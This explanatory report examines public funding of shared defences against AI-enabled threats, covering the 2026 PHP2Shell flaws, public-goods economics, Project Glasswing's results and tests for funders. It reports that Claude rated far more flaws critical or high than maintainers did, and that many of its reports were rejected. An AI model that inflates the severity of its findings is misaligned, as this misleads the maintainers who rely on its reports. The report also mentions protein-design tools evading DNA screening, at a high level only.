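# Public funding of shared defences against AI-enabled threats

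## Shared defences, AI-enabled threats and public goods

A shared defence is a tool, service or stockpile that lowers the risk of attack, or the harm from one, for many parties. Examples include repairs to widely used software and systems that detect new pathogens early. Such defences protect even people who have not paid for them, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. Governments have long funded some of them for this reason. AI has made the problem more urgent because models now help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, and may reduce the skill needed for a biological attack. A public body that wants to respond has to work out which defences private developers will fail to supply, which of those are worth funding, and how to fund them.

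### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language for building websites. It is about thirty years old and open source, so anyone may read, use and change its code. Roughly 70% of the world's websites run on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), Wikipedia depends on it, as do many government sites through the publishing systems WordPress and Drupal. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two security flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to run code on a web server without a password, and then steal data, alter it or attack other machines from there.

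Human developers came across the first flaw in 2024. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, had commissioned an outside audit of PHP's core code, on a budget that limited how much the auditors could cover. The developers dealt with everything the auditors reported, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) by The PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language. While they were doing so, one of them noticed that PHP could misbehave when a request used up its memory. Nobody could find a practical way to attack through it, and clearer problems took priority. The security team drafted several repairs, according to The Next Web's *PHP knew about one of the flaws in 2024* (2026). One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock sites offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of third-party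 extensions. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the repair stalled for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its way of making decisions and its lack of resources.

Using AI models, researchers took twelve days to find a working attack on a PHP problem that had sat for two years because nobody could see how to exploit it. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request, and one of its researchers had found the attack by 11 August, according to the timeline in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). OpenAI's staff found the same flaw that day. Another firm, Wiz, also used AI and reported its findings independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with both vulnerabilities, while Tom's Hardware credits it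 with only the second. People still judged the reports and chose the repairs, with AI models helping to check them, according to the Japanese account in @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026).

The PHP team warned in its *News Archive* (2026) that updating was the only safe choice and that changing settings would block only some routes of attack. Many operators could not update immediately because different kinds of software needed different patches, some patches were not yet available, and each needed testing. Old installations were a bigger obstacle because nearly 73% of them ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find their systems that used PHP, begin with those facing the internet and install the fixed version, as Xinhua's *32 British gov't services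 offline amid PHP security threat* (2026) reported. Organisations that could not do so should apply the temporary measures, and if those were impossible or too slow, they should consider switching the system off. Thirty-two British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took public network services down.

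The foundation behind the repair had only one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, she told Reuters in an interview published by The Straits Times as *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Its money comes from donations and grants, including a 2026 security grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, which The PHP Foundation (2026) acknowledged when it announced a new security team in May. Almost everyone who runs or visits a website benefited from the repair, including some very rich companies. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute both money and people. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but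 the pain isn't over*, complained that the big technology companies do not pay for their share of use.

Barron has an obvious interest in claiming that PHP is under-funded, though the head count makes the claim plausible. Money alone might not have prevented the delay. Changing a consensus rule costs nothing, and the foundation has since begun to allow for majority votes.

### Public, club and private goods

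Economic theory predicts that a project in PHP's position will be short of money. Paul Samuelson (1954), in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, studied goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Later economists, Richard Musgrave among them, set a second property beside that one: the supplier cannot easily keep out people who do not pay. A public good has both properties. Samuelson showed that society has the right amount of such a good when the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all its users added together:

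MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first user, and so on through all n users, and MC is what that unit costs to produce. Suppose a repair costs €300,000 and is worth €100 to each of 10,000 site owners. It is worth €1 million in total, so somebody should make it. But no owner would pay for it alone, and each does best if the others pay. Economists use the term "free riding" for benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

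The two properties sort real defences fairly well. A company's own firewall is a private good because it filters only that company's traffic, and the seller can refuse anyone who does not pay. A threat feed that sends warnings to paying members is a club good, a type that James Buchanan described in 1965. One member's use of a warning does not stop others from using it, but the operator can exclude non-members. The PHP repair is a public good because any number of servers can run the same code, and the project gave it away to everyone. The project even published minimal repairs for three versions that it no longer supports.

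A defence can move from one category to another. Before 21 October the PHP repair was closer to a club good, because the maintainers shared it in confidence with Linux distributors and large web hosts so that they could prepare. OpenAI briefed the NCSC the week before the release. Akamai, an internet-infrastructure company, defends such early warnings in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, arguing that they let suppliers have protection ready the moment a patch appears. Akamai sells such protection, but its argument is reasonable, though the practice disadvantages anyone who isn't warned. Who may have a defence, and when, is partly a choice, which whoever pays for the defence can influence.

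Maintainers' time is what economists call a common-pool resource, like a fishery. Anyone can send the PHP project a bug report, and each report takes up hours that are then unavailable to anyone else. @IT found that from July 2026 the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Barron told Reuters that proposed code changes had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not. AI tools have made reports easy to write, but an experienced person still has to read them.

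A patch, a change to software that removes a flaw, protects only the systems where it is installed. Each owner has to test the patch and risk breaking something, but also gets most of the benefit. Installing patches is therefore largely a private good, though it has some benefit for other people because attackers use captured servers against them.

Publishing a patch can hurt operators who delay installing it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Cloudflare, a web-security company, saw hundreds of thousands of hacking attempts within two hours of the PHP announcement, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. Four weeks later, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the repair, according to figures from the firm Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), and suspected China-linked hackers had used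 the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government. Censys counted over 50 million exposed servers, whereas Akamai cites estimates from two million to more than five million, so the absolute number is unreliable. The NCSC tried to get more operators to install the repair by sending out 50,000 notifications with advice on what to do, according to News' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026). A funder that pays only for a repair will mainly protect the operators who would install it promptly anyway.

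### How the efforts of many parties combine

Public goods also differ in how one party's effort adds to another's. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, set out three cases. Let x₁ to xₙ be the efforts of n parties, and X the protection that all of them receive:

- sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest effort: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best single effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

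When people search a large body of code for flaws, the result is close to the sum of their efforts, because each extra reviewer has some chance of finding what the others missed. After Calif's first report, Wiz reported a further route of attack on 24 August and OpenAI another on 18 September. Vaccination against a contagious disease works similarly, because each vaccinated person leaves the disease one fewer path. In such cases a funder can pay for additional effort wherever it is cheapest, and it hardly matters who supplies it. The main worry is that others will do less because the funder is doing more.

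Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest effort with a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land, and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. Secrecy before a patch also depends on the weakest effort. The circle that knew about the PHP flaws kept quiet for two months, but on 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate on forums, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working on real targets. Chainguard, a security company with early access, released software containing the repair ahead of time, which allowed attackers to study the changes before most users could install them. Screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences has the same weakness, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one manufacturer that does not check.

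When everyone's protection depends on whoever makes the least effort, extra spending by the most careful participant adds nothing. A funder should instead help the participants who are furthest behind, or a government should make a minimum effort compulsory if they can afford it but are unwilling. Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage in this case than with other public goods, because anyone who does less than the rest also lowers their own protection. But real cases seldom follow the formula strictly. Whittaker judged that the PHP embargo had largely held despite the leaks, and the identification numbers came out without any technical details.

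Writing the repair depends on the best single effort, because one sound repair serves every user and a second adds nothing. PHP's developers, for example, had several candidate repairs in 2024 and needed one they could trust. Vaccine design is similar, since one highly effective vaccine against a new virus can serve everybody. Free riding is worst here because every party can hope that somebody more capable will do the job. A funder should give one able team enough money to finish before it splits the money among ten. But it is often unclear beforehand which team will succeed, which is a reason to back a few at once or to pay on results. Push funding, such as grants and most research contracts, pays for work whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding, such as prizes and purchase guarantees, pays only for a specified result.

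One defence can pass through all three cases, and money spent on one step may not help with the next. The money for the German audit funded a search for flaws, which led a developer to the first flaw. PHP then lacked the capacity to settle on a repair and finish it, and further audits would not have supplied that.

### AI-enabled threats in 2026

AI has so far sped up the search for software flaws more than their repair. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, the programme under which Calif later examined PHP. Engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in important open-source projects and then help the maintainers fix them. Anthropic has a comparable programme, Project Glasswing. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Patch the Planet's first week uncovered hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, with 64 proposed code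 changes and 51 filed issues. OpenAI's June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), acknowledged that finding flaws does not protect anyone by itself, and Trail of Bits warned that already stretched maintainers must separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms.

Attackers can run the same kind of search, and they have less to do afterwards. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, told the Associated Press that a defender who finds a flaw still needs a tested and approved replacement. It is harder to establish how far criminals and states already use AI this way. Amazon reported some exploitation of the PHP flaws before the public announcement, while Barron said that the foundation had no evidence of any success before then. Both may be right if the early attempts failed or the foundation's partners did not see them. Whittaker thought that the early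 attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, but neither explanation establishes whether they used AI.

Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that nobody would have exploited the flaws without AI, so they would have stayed harmless. On that view, the defenders created the danger they then dealt with. This seems to underestimate attackers, because two companies found the flaws independently within weeks, and a well-equipped attacker could presumably have done the same. The objection is stronger for operators who could not patch, because disclosure put them at risk without giving them a remedy. The offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending, depends here on how fast repairs spread as well as on who finds the flaws first.

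The evidence on biological misuse is thinner. Götting and colleagues (2025) found in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions from the experts' own fields. It is less clear whether access to such knowledge lets a novice produce a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building one. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result does not rule out that current models, which are far more capable, would help a novice more.

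AI tools that design proteins pose a separate problem. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used them to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and found that DNA-screening software missed many of the variants. The software's makers then issued a patch that caught most of them. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the toxins, so it is uncertain how many of the variants would have been harmful. Calif could prove its attack by running it against a server, but nobody can responsibly do the same with a pathogen, so a public funder will probably have to decide on biological defences while experts still disagree about the size of the threat.

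## Finding out whether private developers will supply too little

Before a public funder pays for a defence, it has to guess what would happen if it did nothing. Some defences will appear anyway, because a company can sell them or because one large user needs them badly enough to pay. Public money spent on those has little additionality, meaning that most of the outcome would have happened without it. Comparing a developer's costs with its returns shows why a funder might expect other defences not to appear.

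### When a developer will build

A developer who builds a defence bears its whole cost, C. The defence is worth B to all its users together, but the developer captures only a share of that, s, through sales, subscriptions or lower losses of its own. It builds if sB is greater than C, whereas society gains whenever B is greater than C. Private developers therefore leave out the defences that lie between the two conditions:

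C < B < C/s

Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $50,000 to each of 1,000 organisations, or $50 million in total. A developer who could capture 10% of that value would earn only $5 million, so it does not build the tool, and society forgoes a net gain of $40 million. The developer would break even if it could charge every organisation $10,000, but it cannot do that if organisations can copy the code or benefit from others' copies without having their own.

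A large public benefit is not enough to justify public money, because a developer who captures 10% of a tool's value will still build anything worth more than ten times its cost. If the same tool were worth $150 million, it would bring in $15 million and need no help.

One large user can also change the result. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group may get its public good if a single member gains enough to pay for it alone. If the example also included a cloud company that would gain $12 million from the tool, that company would pay the $10 million and come out $2 million ahead, and the other 1,000 organisations would get their $50 million benefit for free. A public grant would only save the cloud company money. If the company's gain were $8 million, it would not pay for the whole tool, but slightly more than $2 million from somebody else would be enough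 to persuade it. However, the funder cannot see the gain, and a company that would gain $12 million has an incentive to claim it would gain only $8 million. If two companies would each gain $12 million, each may also wait for the other to pay.

Olson added that a large member will usually stop paying too early, because it ignores what further effort is worth to everyone else. Hal Varian (2004) worked this out for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using Hirshleifer's three cases. Let P(X) be the chance that a system works when its users put in a total effort of X. User i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort. Where efforts add up, user i would like the total to reach the point where

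vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ

P′(X) is the rise in the chance of success from one more unit of effort. The user with the highest ratio of v to c wants the largest total effort, so that user supplies all of it and the others supply nothing. By Samuelson's rule, society should add effort until the sum of all users' values, multiplied by P′(X), equals the lowest cost at which anyone can supply one more unit.

Suppose a failure would cost a bank $10 million and 40 small firms $1 million each, and the chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where x is total spending in millions of dollars. The bank spends about $2.3 million, which leaves a 10% chance of failure, and the small firms add nothing. Someone who counted all $50 million of possible losses would spend about $3.9 million and reduce the chance to 2%, so the defence the bank pays for is too small. If a funder simply offers the missing $1.6 million, the bank may cut its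 own spending by the same amount, which is called crowding out.

Varian found that when protection depends on whoever makes the least effort, the user with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level for everyone. His model assumes that users act separately and cannot sign contracts with each other, but real companies can form coalitions, and several have.

### How much innovators capture

The first example depends entirely on the 10% figure. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons why private companies would invest too little in new knowledge. The work is risky, the inventor can keep only part of the value, and knowledge costs as much to produce for one user as for a million. Arrow also noted that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge it before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have. Someone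 who finds a flaw in a program has this problem when trying to sell the information to the program's owner.

Raising the price is an imperfect solution. The developer earns more, but some users, probably including small hospitals and volunteer projects, go without a tool that would have cost nothing to give them.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated the captured share from data on profits, prices and productivity in American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He put their initial share at around 7% and judged that competition then reduced the extra profit by about 20% a year. If the developer in the example captured 2.2%, it would earn $1.1 million, and it would build only tools worth at least 45 times their cost.

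A funder shouldn't use that number in its own calculations, because it is an average for a whole economy. The productivity growth behind it also includes gains from experience and public research that no company could have charged for, so the share that private inventors keep of their own inventions is probably higher. That share must also vary a great deal between defences, such as a firewall that a company sells and a free software library that a volunteer repairs. Despite the low average share, the American economy produced a great many innovations in those years, presumably because many were worth far more than they cost.

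### Who bears the cost of misuse

AI companies also differ from other developers because attackers can use their models to harm other people. When an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the model's developer keeps the subscription fee. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to count only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on safeguards or how long to test before a release.

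*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the safeguards in AI models as imperfect and left to each firm's discretion. Anyone with enough skill can also remove them from models whose parameters are public. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), by CNAS researchers Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage AI risks in the national interest.

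This problem is separate from the captured share, because a developer might earn the full value of every defence it sells and still release a model too early. Subsidies for defence do not change that decision. Legal liability is the more direct remedy, but it requires showing which model an attacker used, and in the PHP case nobody could establish whether the early attackers had used AI at all.

### Project Glasswing

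In theory, companies will give little to defences they cannot sell. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good test because the company publishes figures on its results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release generally and that is very good at finding software flaws. The recipients were the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for free use of its models and $4 million in donations (*Project Glasswing*). Of the donations, $2.5 million went to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (Linux Foundation, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits (*Bringing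 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

The original offer contained about $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. Credits cost Anthropic less than cash, since it presumably counts them at its selling price and pays only for the computing. They are useful for searching code and drafting repairs, but a project cannot use them to pay the person who decides whether a repair is safe.

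Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
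| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one roughly tripled. Some of the unpatched reports were recent, and repairs take time. Some may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

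Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, produced a much harsher count from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 findings marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed.

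Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that the 217 flaws are those marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The larger figure is the better guide to how many flaws have been repaired, and it weakens the claim that repairs have stalled. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded Anthropic's total of patched flaws as 421, so that total rose by 208 while the ledger gained 15.

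Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger don't support Garrity's further inference that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. His broader point about delay has better support, because he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

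His evidence on severity is more damaging. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, had a similar experience. Of 34 Anthropic reports that he published, he rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic's accuracy rate of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and counts real flaws as accurate findings even if maintainers will never fix them.

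These totals exclude flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, where the results look much better. Mozilla used the model on its Firefox browser and patched 271 flaws, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Users of Claude Security, a scanning service that Anthropic offers to businesses, patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Around the same time, maintainers of 281 open-source projects had patched 97 flaws.

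This roughly fits the captured-benefit argument that organisations repair software quickly when they own it and lose money if it fails. The comparison is imperfect because the flaws differed in severity and a company can change its own code without asking outsiders. Mozilla also gives Firefox away, so ownership may matter less than having paid engineers.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The extra searching has added to the work of maintaining OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. In 2025 the project's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month. By the summer of 2026 it was receiving as many as 70, according to an article from the project in Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months OpenSSL received slightly more than 400 vulnerability reports, of which 43 led to a published vulnerability. Somebody still had to read, reproduce and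 answer the rest, which took work because showing that a flaw is harmless is often harder than confirming that it is dangerous.

If an engineer spends four hours on each report, which may well be an underestimate, 70 reports a month take 280 hours. That is nearly two full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to write fixes, and more scanning would add to the backlog.

The search for software vulnerabilities has grown because finders benefit from it. AI companies can use it to show off a model, security firms can sell it as a service, and a finder can claim public credit without having to sell the information. Several finders then report the same flaw. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept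 sending in the same flaws. Some banks have found vulnerabilities that they are not equipped to fix. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged the imbalance between finding and fixing, as OpenAI did. HotHardware reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The imbalance is partly due to the quality of reports, which may improve. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that since the spring maintainers have received a flood of real findings, where they used to get mostly junk. Better reports, with a tested repair attached, would save maintainers time, but they would still need people who know the code well enough to accept or refuse the repair.

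### Shields, support contracts and pledges

OpenAI and Cisco have worked on a later step, when a flaw is public but many operators have not yet installed the patch. On 23 November 2026 they released Shirudo, an open-source tool for Linux computers. It lets an operator load a small program, called a shield, that blocks the action an attack needs while the service keeps running. OpenAI describes a test in which its coding tool Codex wrote a shield against Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java programming language. The shield checked the input to one routine and stopped the attack without a restart.

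Shirudo would help operators like those who still had not repaired their PHP servers after four weeks if it works widely, but it is too early to count on that. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that the builders ran the test themselves, the software is a pre-release version, and production use requires a modified Linux kernel and a particular security chip. An engineer at Isovalent, the Cisco subsidiary involved, has said that his team often finds flaws for which a shield has no suitable place to attach.

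OpenAI's president Greg Brockman argued, in ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*, that it makes sense to build the tools in the open because so many teams rely on the same software. Cisco has a more direct interest in sharing them. Shirudo is a rewrite of an older open-source tool on which Cisco runs Live Protect, and Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) describes Live Protect as giving Cisco's customers temporary shields. Cisco can share the underlying tool and still earn money from what it builds on top, which gives it a reason to maintain that tool, at least while the product sells.

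IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, have put far more money behind Project Lightwell: $5 billion, according to Poireault. Red Hat engineer Máirín Duffy told him that the project aims to serve the company's business customers where the open-source packages they use are at risk. For those customers, Lightwell is a club good. How much everyone else gains will depend on how fully and quickly the repairs reach the original projects.

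The $5 billion is 1,250 times the cash that Anthropic donated to open-source security groups at Glasswing's launch. The two sums aren't really comparable, since one is a business investment and the other a gift, but the difference illustrates that companies will spend heavily on securing open-source software when they have customers to charge for it.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised even more. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". It compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. It did not divide the sum or set a timetable. Most of the foundation's wealth was its stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion, so what it can pay depends on how well the company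 does. A public funder should therefore count only grants that the foundation has made or scheduled for the defence in question.

### Who pays for independent evidence

Published research on what AI models can do for attackers is also a public good. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) maps who funds it and finds well-established groups of donors in AI and in cybersecurity, but very little funding where the two fields meet. In AI, the American funder Coefficient Giving had made about $330 million in grants by 2023. In cybersecurity, the Hewlett Foundation gave $160 million over a decade and then ended its programme as planned. Between the two fields, the Forum found one pooled fund, financed by AI companies and foundations, with initial commitments of a little over $10 million. In July 2026, Hewlett announced a new five-year, $100 million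 programme whose scope includes AI threats to critical infrastructure.

Governments have filled the gap unevenly. Britain and Canada pay for outside research on AI safety and security. Germany's and Japan's new institutes are building their own capacity to test models but have not so far funded outside researchers.

The Forum also calculates that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, philanthropists give about $1 to research on its safety and security. That ratio compares worldwide commercial investment with charitable giving alone, so it leaves out spending by governments and on companies' own safety teams. It also doesn't establish how much should be spent. The Forum thinks the way funders divide the money is a bigger problem than a shortage of it. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is recruiting funders for a coalition to address the problem.

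Even so, the case for public money seems stronger here than for scanning. A company that pays for tests of its own model has a reason to prefer reassuring results, and outside researchers often depend on the same company for access to the model. Private funding can also end suddenly. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had committed about $30 million to AI safety when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and its grantees lost their support.

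### Why companies pay anyway

Companies have given more than the simplest version of the argument predicts, and one thing they get in return is publicity. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company had not released enough detail to explain why. A company may do useful work to improve its reputation, but finding ten thousand flaws makes a better headline than repairing a hundred. Companies seeking publicity therefore have more reason to find flaws, which is already well supplied, than to repair them.

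Sales are probably the more dependable motive. Anthropic announced its $35 million in credits when it announced that paying customers could now run their scans on its strongest model. CNAS expects business and government buyers to be more cautious than consumers. That gives AI companies that serve them a reason to invest in security, and these buyers can ask for proof of that security.

Liability and regulation could push in the same direction. CNAS recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable for AI misuse and encourage insurance against it, which suggests that neither pressure is strong yet. Fear of future rules may explain some of what companies do voluntarily, though it is hard to observe. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still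 voluntary and a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. Several companies also bore the cost of adding safeguards to new models that year, with no customer to charge for it, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

In the earlier formula, all these motives raise s, the share of the benefit the company captures. They raise it most for defences that people can see or buy. A company can also withdraw its support when its priorities change.

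The backlog of unpatched flaws doesn't prove under-provision either. By Samuelson's rule, developers are supplying too few repairs only if the next one would be worth more to all users together than it costs. A repair that takes an engineer three days at $1,000 a day must therefore prevent more than $3,000 of expected damage. Anthropic found a flaw in the wolfSSL encryption library that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Repairing it easily passes the test because billions of devices use the library, but repairing a crash in code that no outsider can reach does not. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Most of the flaws may have been minor, or they may have been repaired before attackers could use them, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

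### Questions to ask about a single defence

General arguments can tell a funder where to look, but it has to settle the matter defence by defence. Most of what it needs to ask is fairly ordinary:

- Who gains most from this defence? If one user's gain exceeds the whole cost, why hasn't that user paid already? There may be a good answer, such as a rival that would benefit equally.
- Can a supplier turn away people who do not pay? A similar product already on sale is evidence that somebody captures enough to build it, though its price may exclude the organisations that the funder most wants to protect.
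- Which step is short of capacity? Maintainers can usually say how many reports arrive, how many are real and how long a repair waits. Where 70 reports a month reach a handful of engineers, the funder should not buy another scanner.
- What have companies promised, in what form and until when? A payroll needs cash, and "up to $100 million" sets only a maximum.
- Would the defence arrive in time without public money? A company may be willing to build next year something that operators need this winter. Bringing it forward can be worth paying for, but it is worth less than a defence that would never have existed.
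- Is the next unit worth its cost? Maintainers can rank their own backlog, and if the flaws at the top are trivial, the money will do more good elsewhere.
- What would the applicant do if the funder refused? Applicants tend to answer that they would do nothing. Budgets and plans that they wrote before they knew public money was available are better evidence.

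## Deciding which defences deserve public money

A funder looking for under-supplied defences will probably find more than it can afford. Some would help attackers about as much as defenders, some would arrive too late, and some would never be installed. To choose well, the funder has to guess how a technology will affect both attackers and defenders over several years. People were working on this problem well before current AI models existed.

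### Where the tests come from

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a useful but dangerous technology, but he thought governments could influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They say protection can come from making the risky technology safer, limiting its harm, or replacing it with something less risky.

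Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin feared, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), that an authority strong enough to control every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous. He proposed "defensive accelerationism", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier and that people can use without a central controller. This approach has a practical advantage even for funders who don't share his politics, since a repaired software library works for anyone who installs it and needs no regulator.

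The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asked specialists to turn such ideas into projects, which it published as *The Launch Sequence*. In the foreword, *Preparing for Launch* (2025), IFP says it wanted projects that commercial incentives are unlikely to produce, that could be finished or fully set up by 2030, and that advances in AI make especially important. It also criticises the original idea of differential technology development for considering only risks and ignoring the benefits of faster progress. That is a fair point for funders too, because a defence that also prevents ordinary illness or software crashes is useful even if no attack comes.

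The foreword also uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare between the appearance of evidence of a dangerous new capability and the capability becoming widely available. The evidence may come from benchmarks or from an AI company's experience with an unreleased model. The buffer may be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best models anyone can download. Work on a defence that takes three years to build therefore has to start before the evidence appears.

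### Four tests

A funder can put these questions to a candidate in order, and stop when the answer is bad enough:

- Does it help defenders more than attackers?
- Would it exist anyway?
- Can it be in place before the threat arrives?
- What will limit its use once it exists?

The order saves work because a tool that mainly helps attackers does harm no matter how soon it arrives, and studying how people would adopt a tool is pointless if a company is about to release it for free.

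A rough formula ties the answers together:

V = B × a × t × u − C

A defence is worth funding if B × a × t × u is greater than C, the cost to the funder. B is what the defence would be worth if everyone it could protect had it in time, minus any help it gives attackers. The share of that value that would not exist without the funding is a, the chance that the defence is ready in time is t, and the share of the benefit that survives patchy adoption is u. Suppose a defence could be worth $1 billion, but half of that value would have appeared anyway, the defence has a 60% chance of being ready in time, and patchy adoption would leave 20% of the benefit. The expected value of funding it is $60 million, so a $100 million grant would cost more than it is worth.

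Nobody will know these numbers precisely, so the formula is more useful when worked backwards to find how much additionality and adoption a proposal needs to break even, and then to judge whether that is believable.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that settling whether attack or defence currently has the advantage may not be very useful, since the goal either way is to shift the balance towards defence. For a funder, the practical question is how the balance changes when both sides get better tools.

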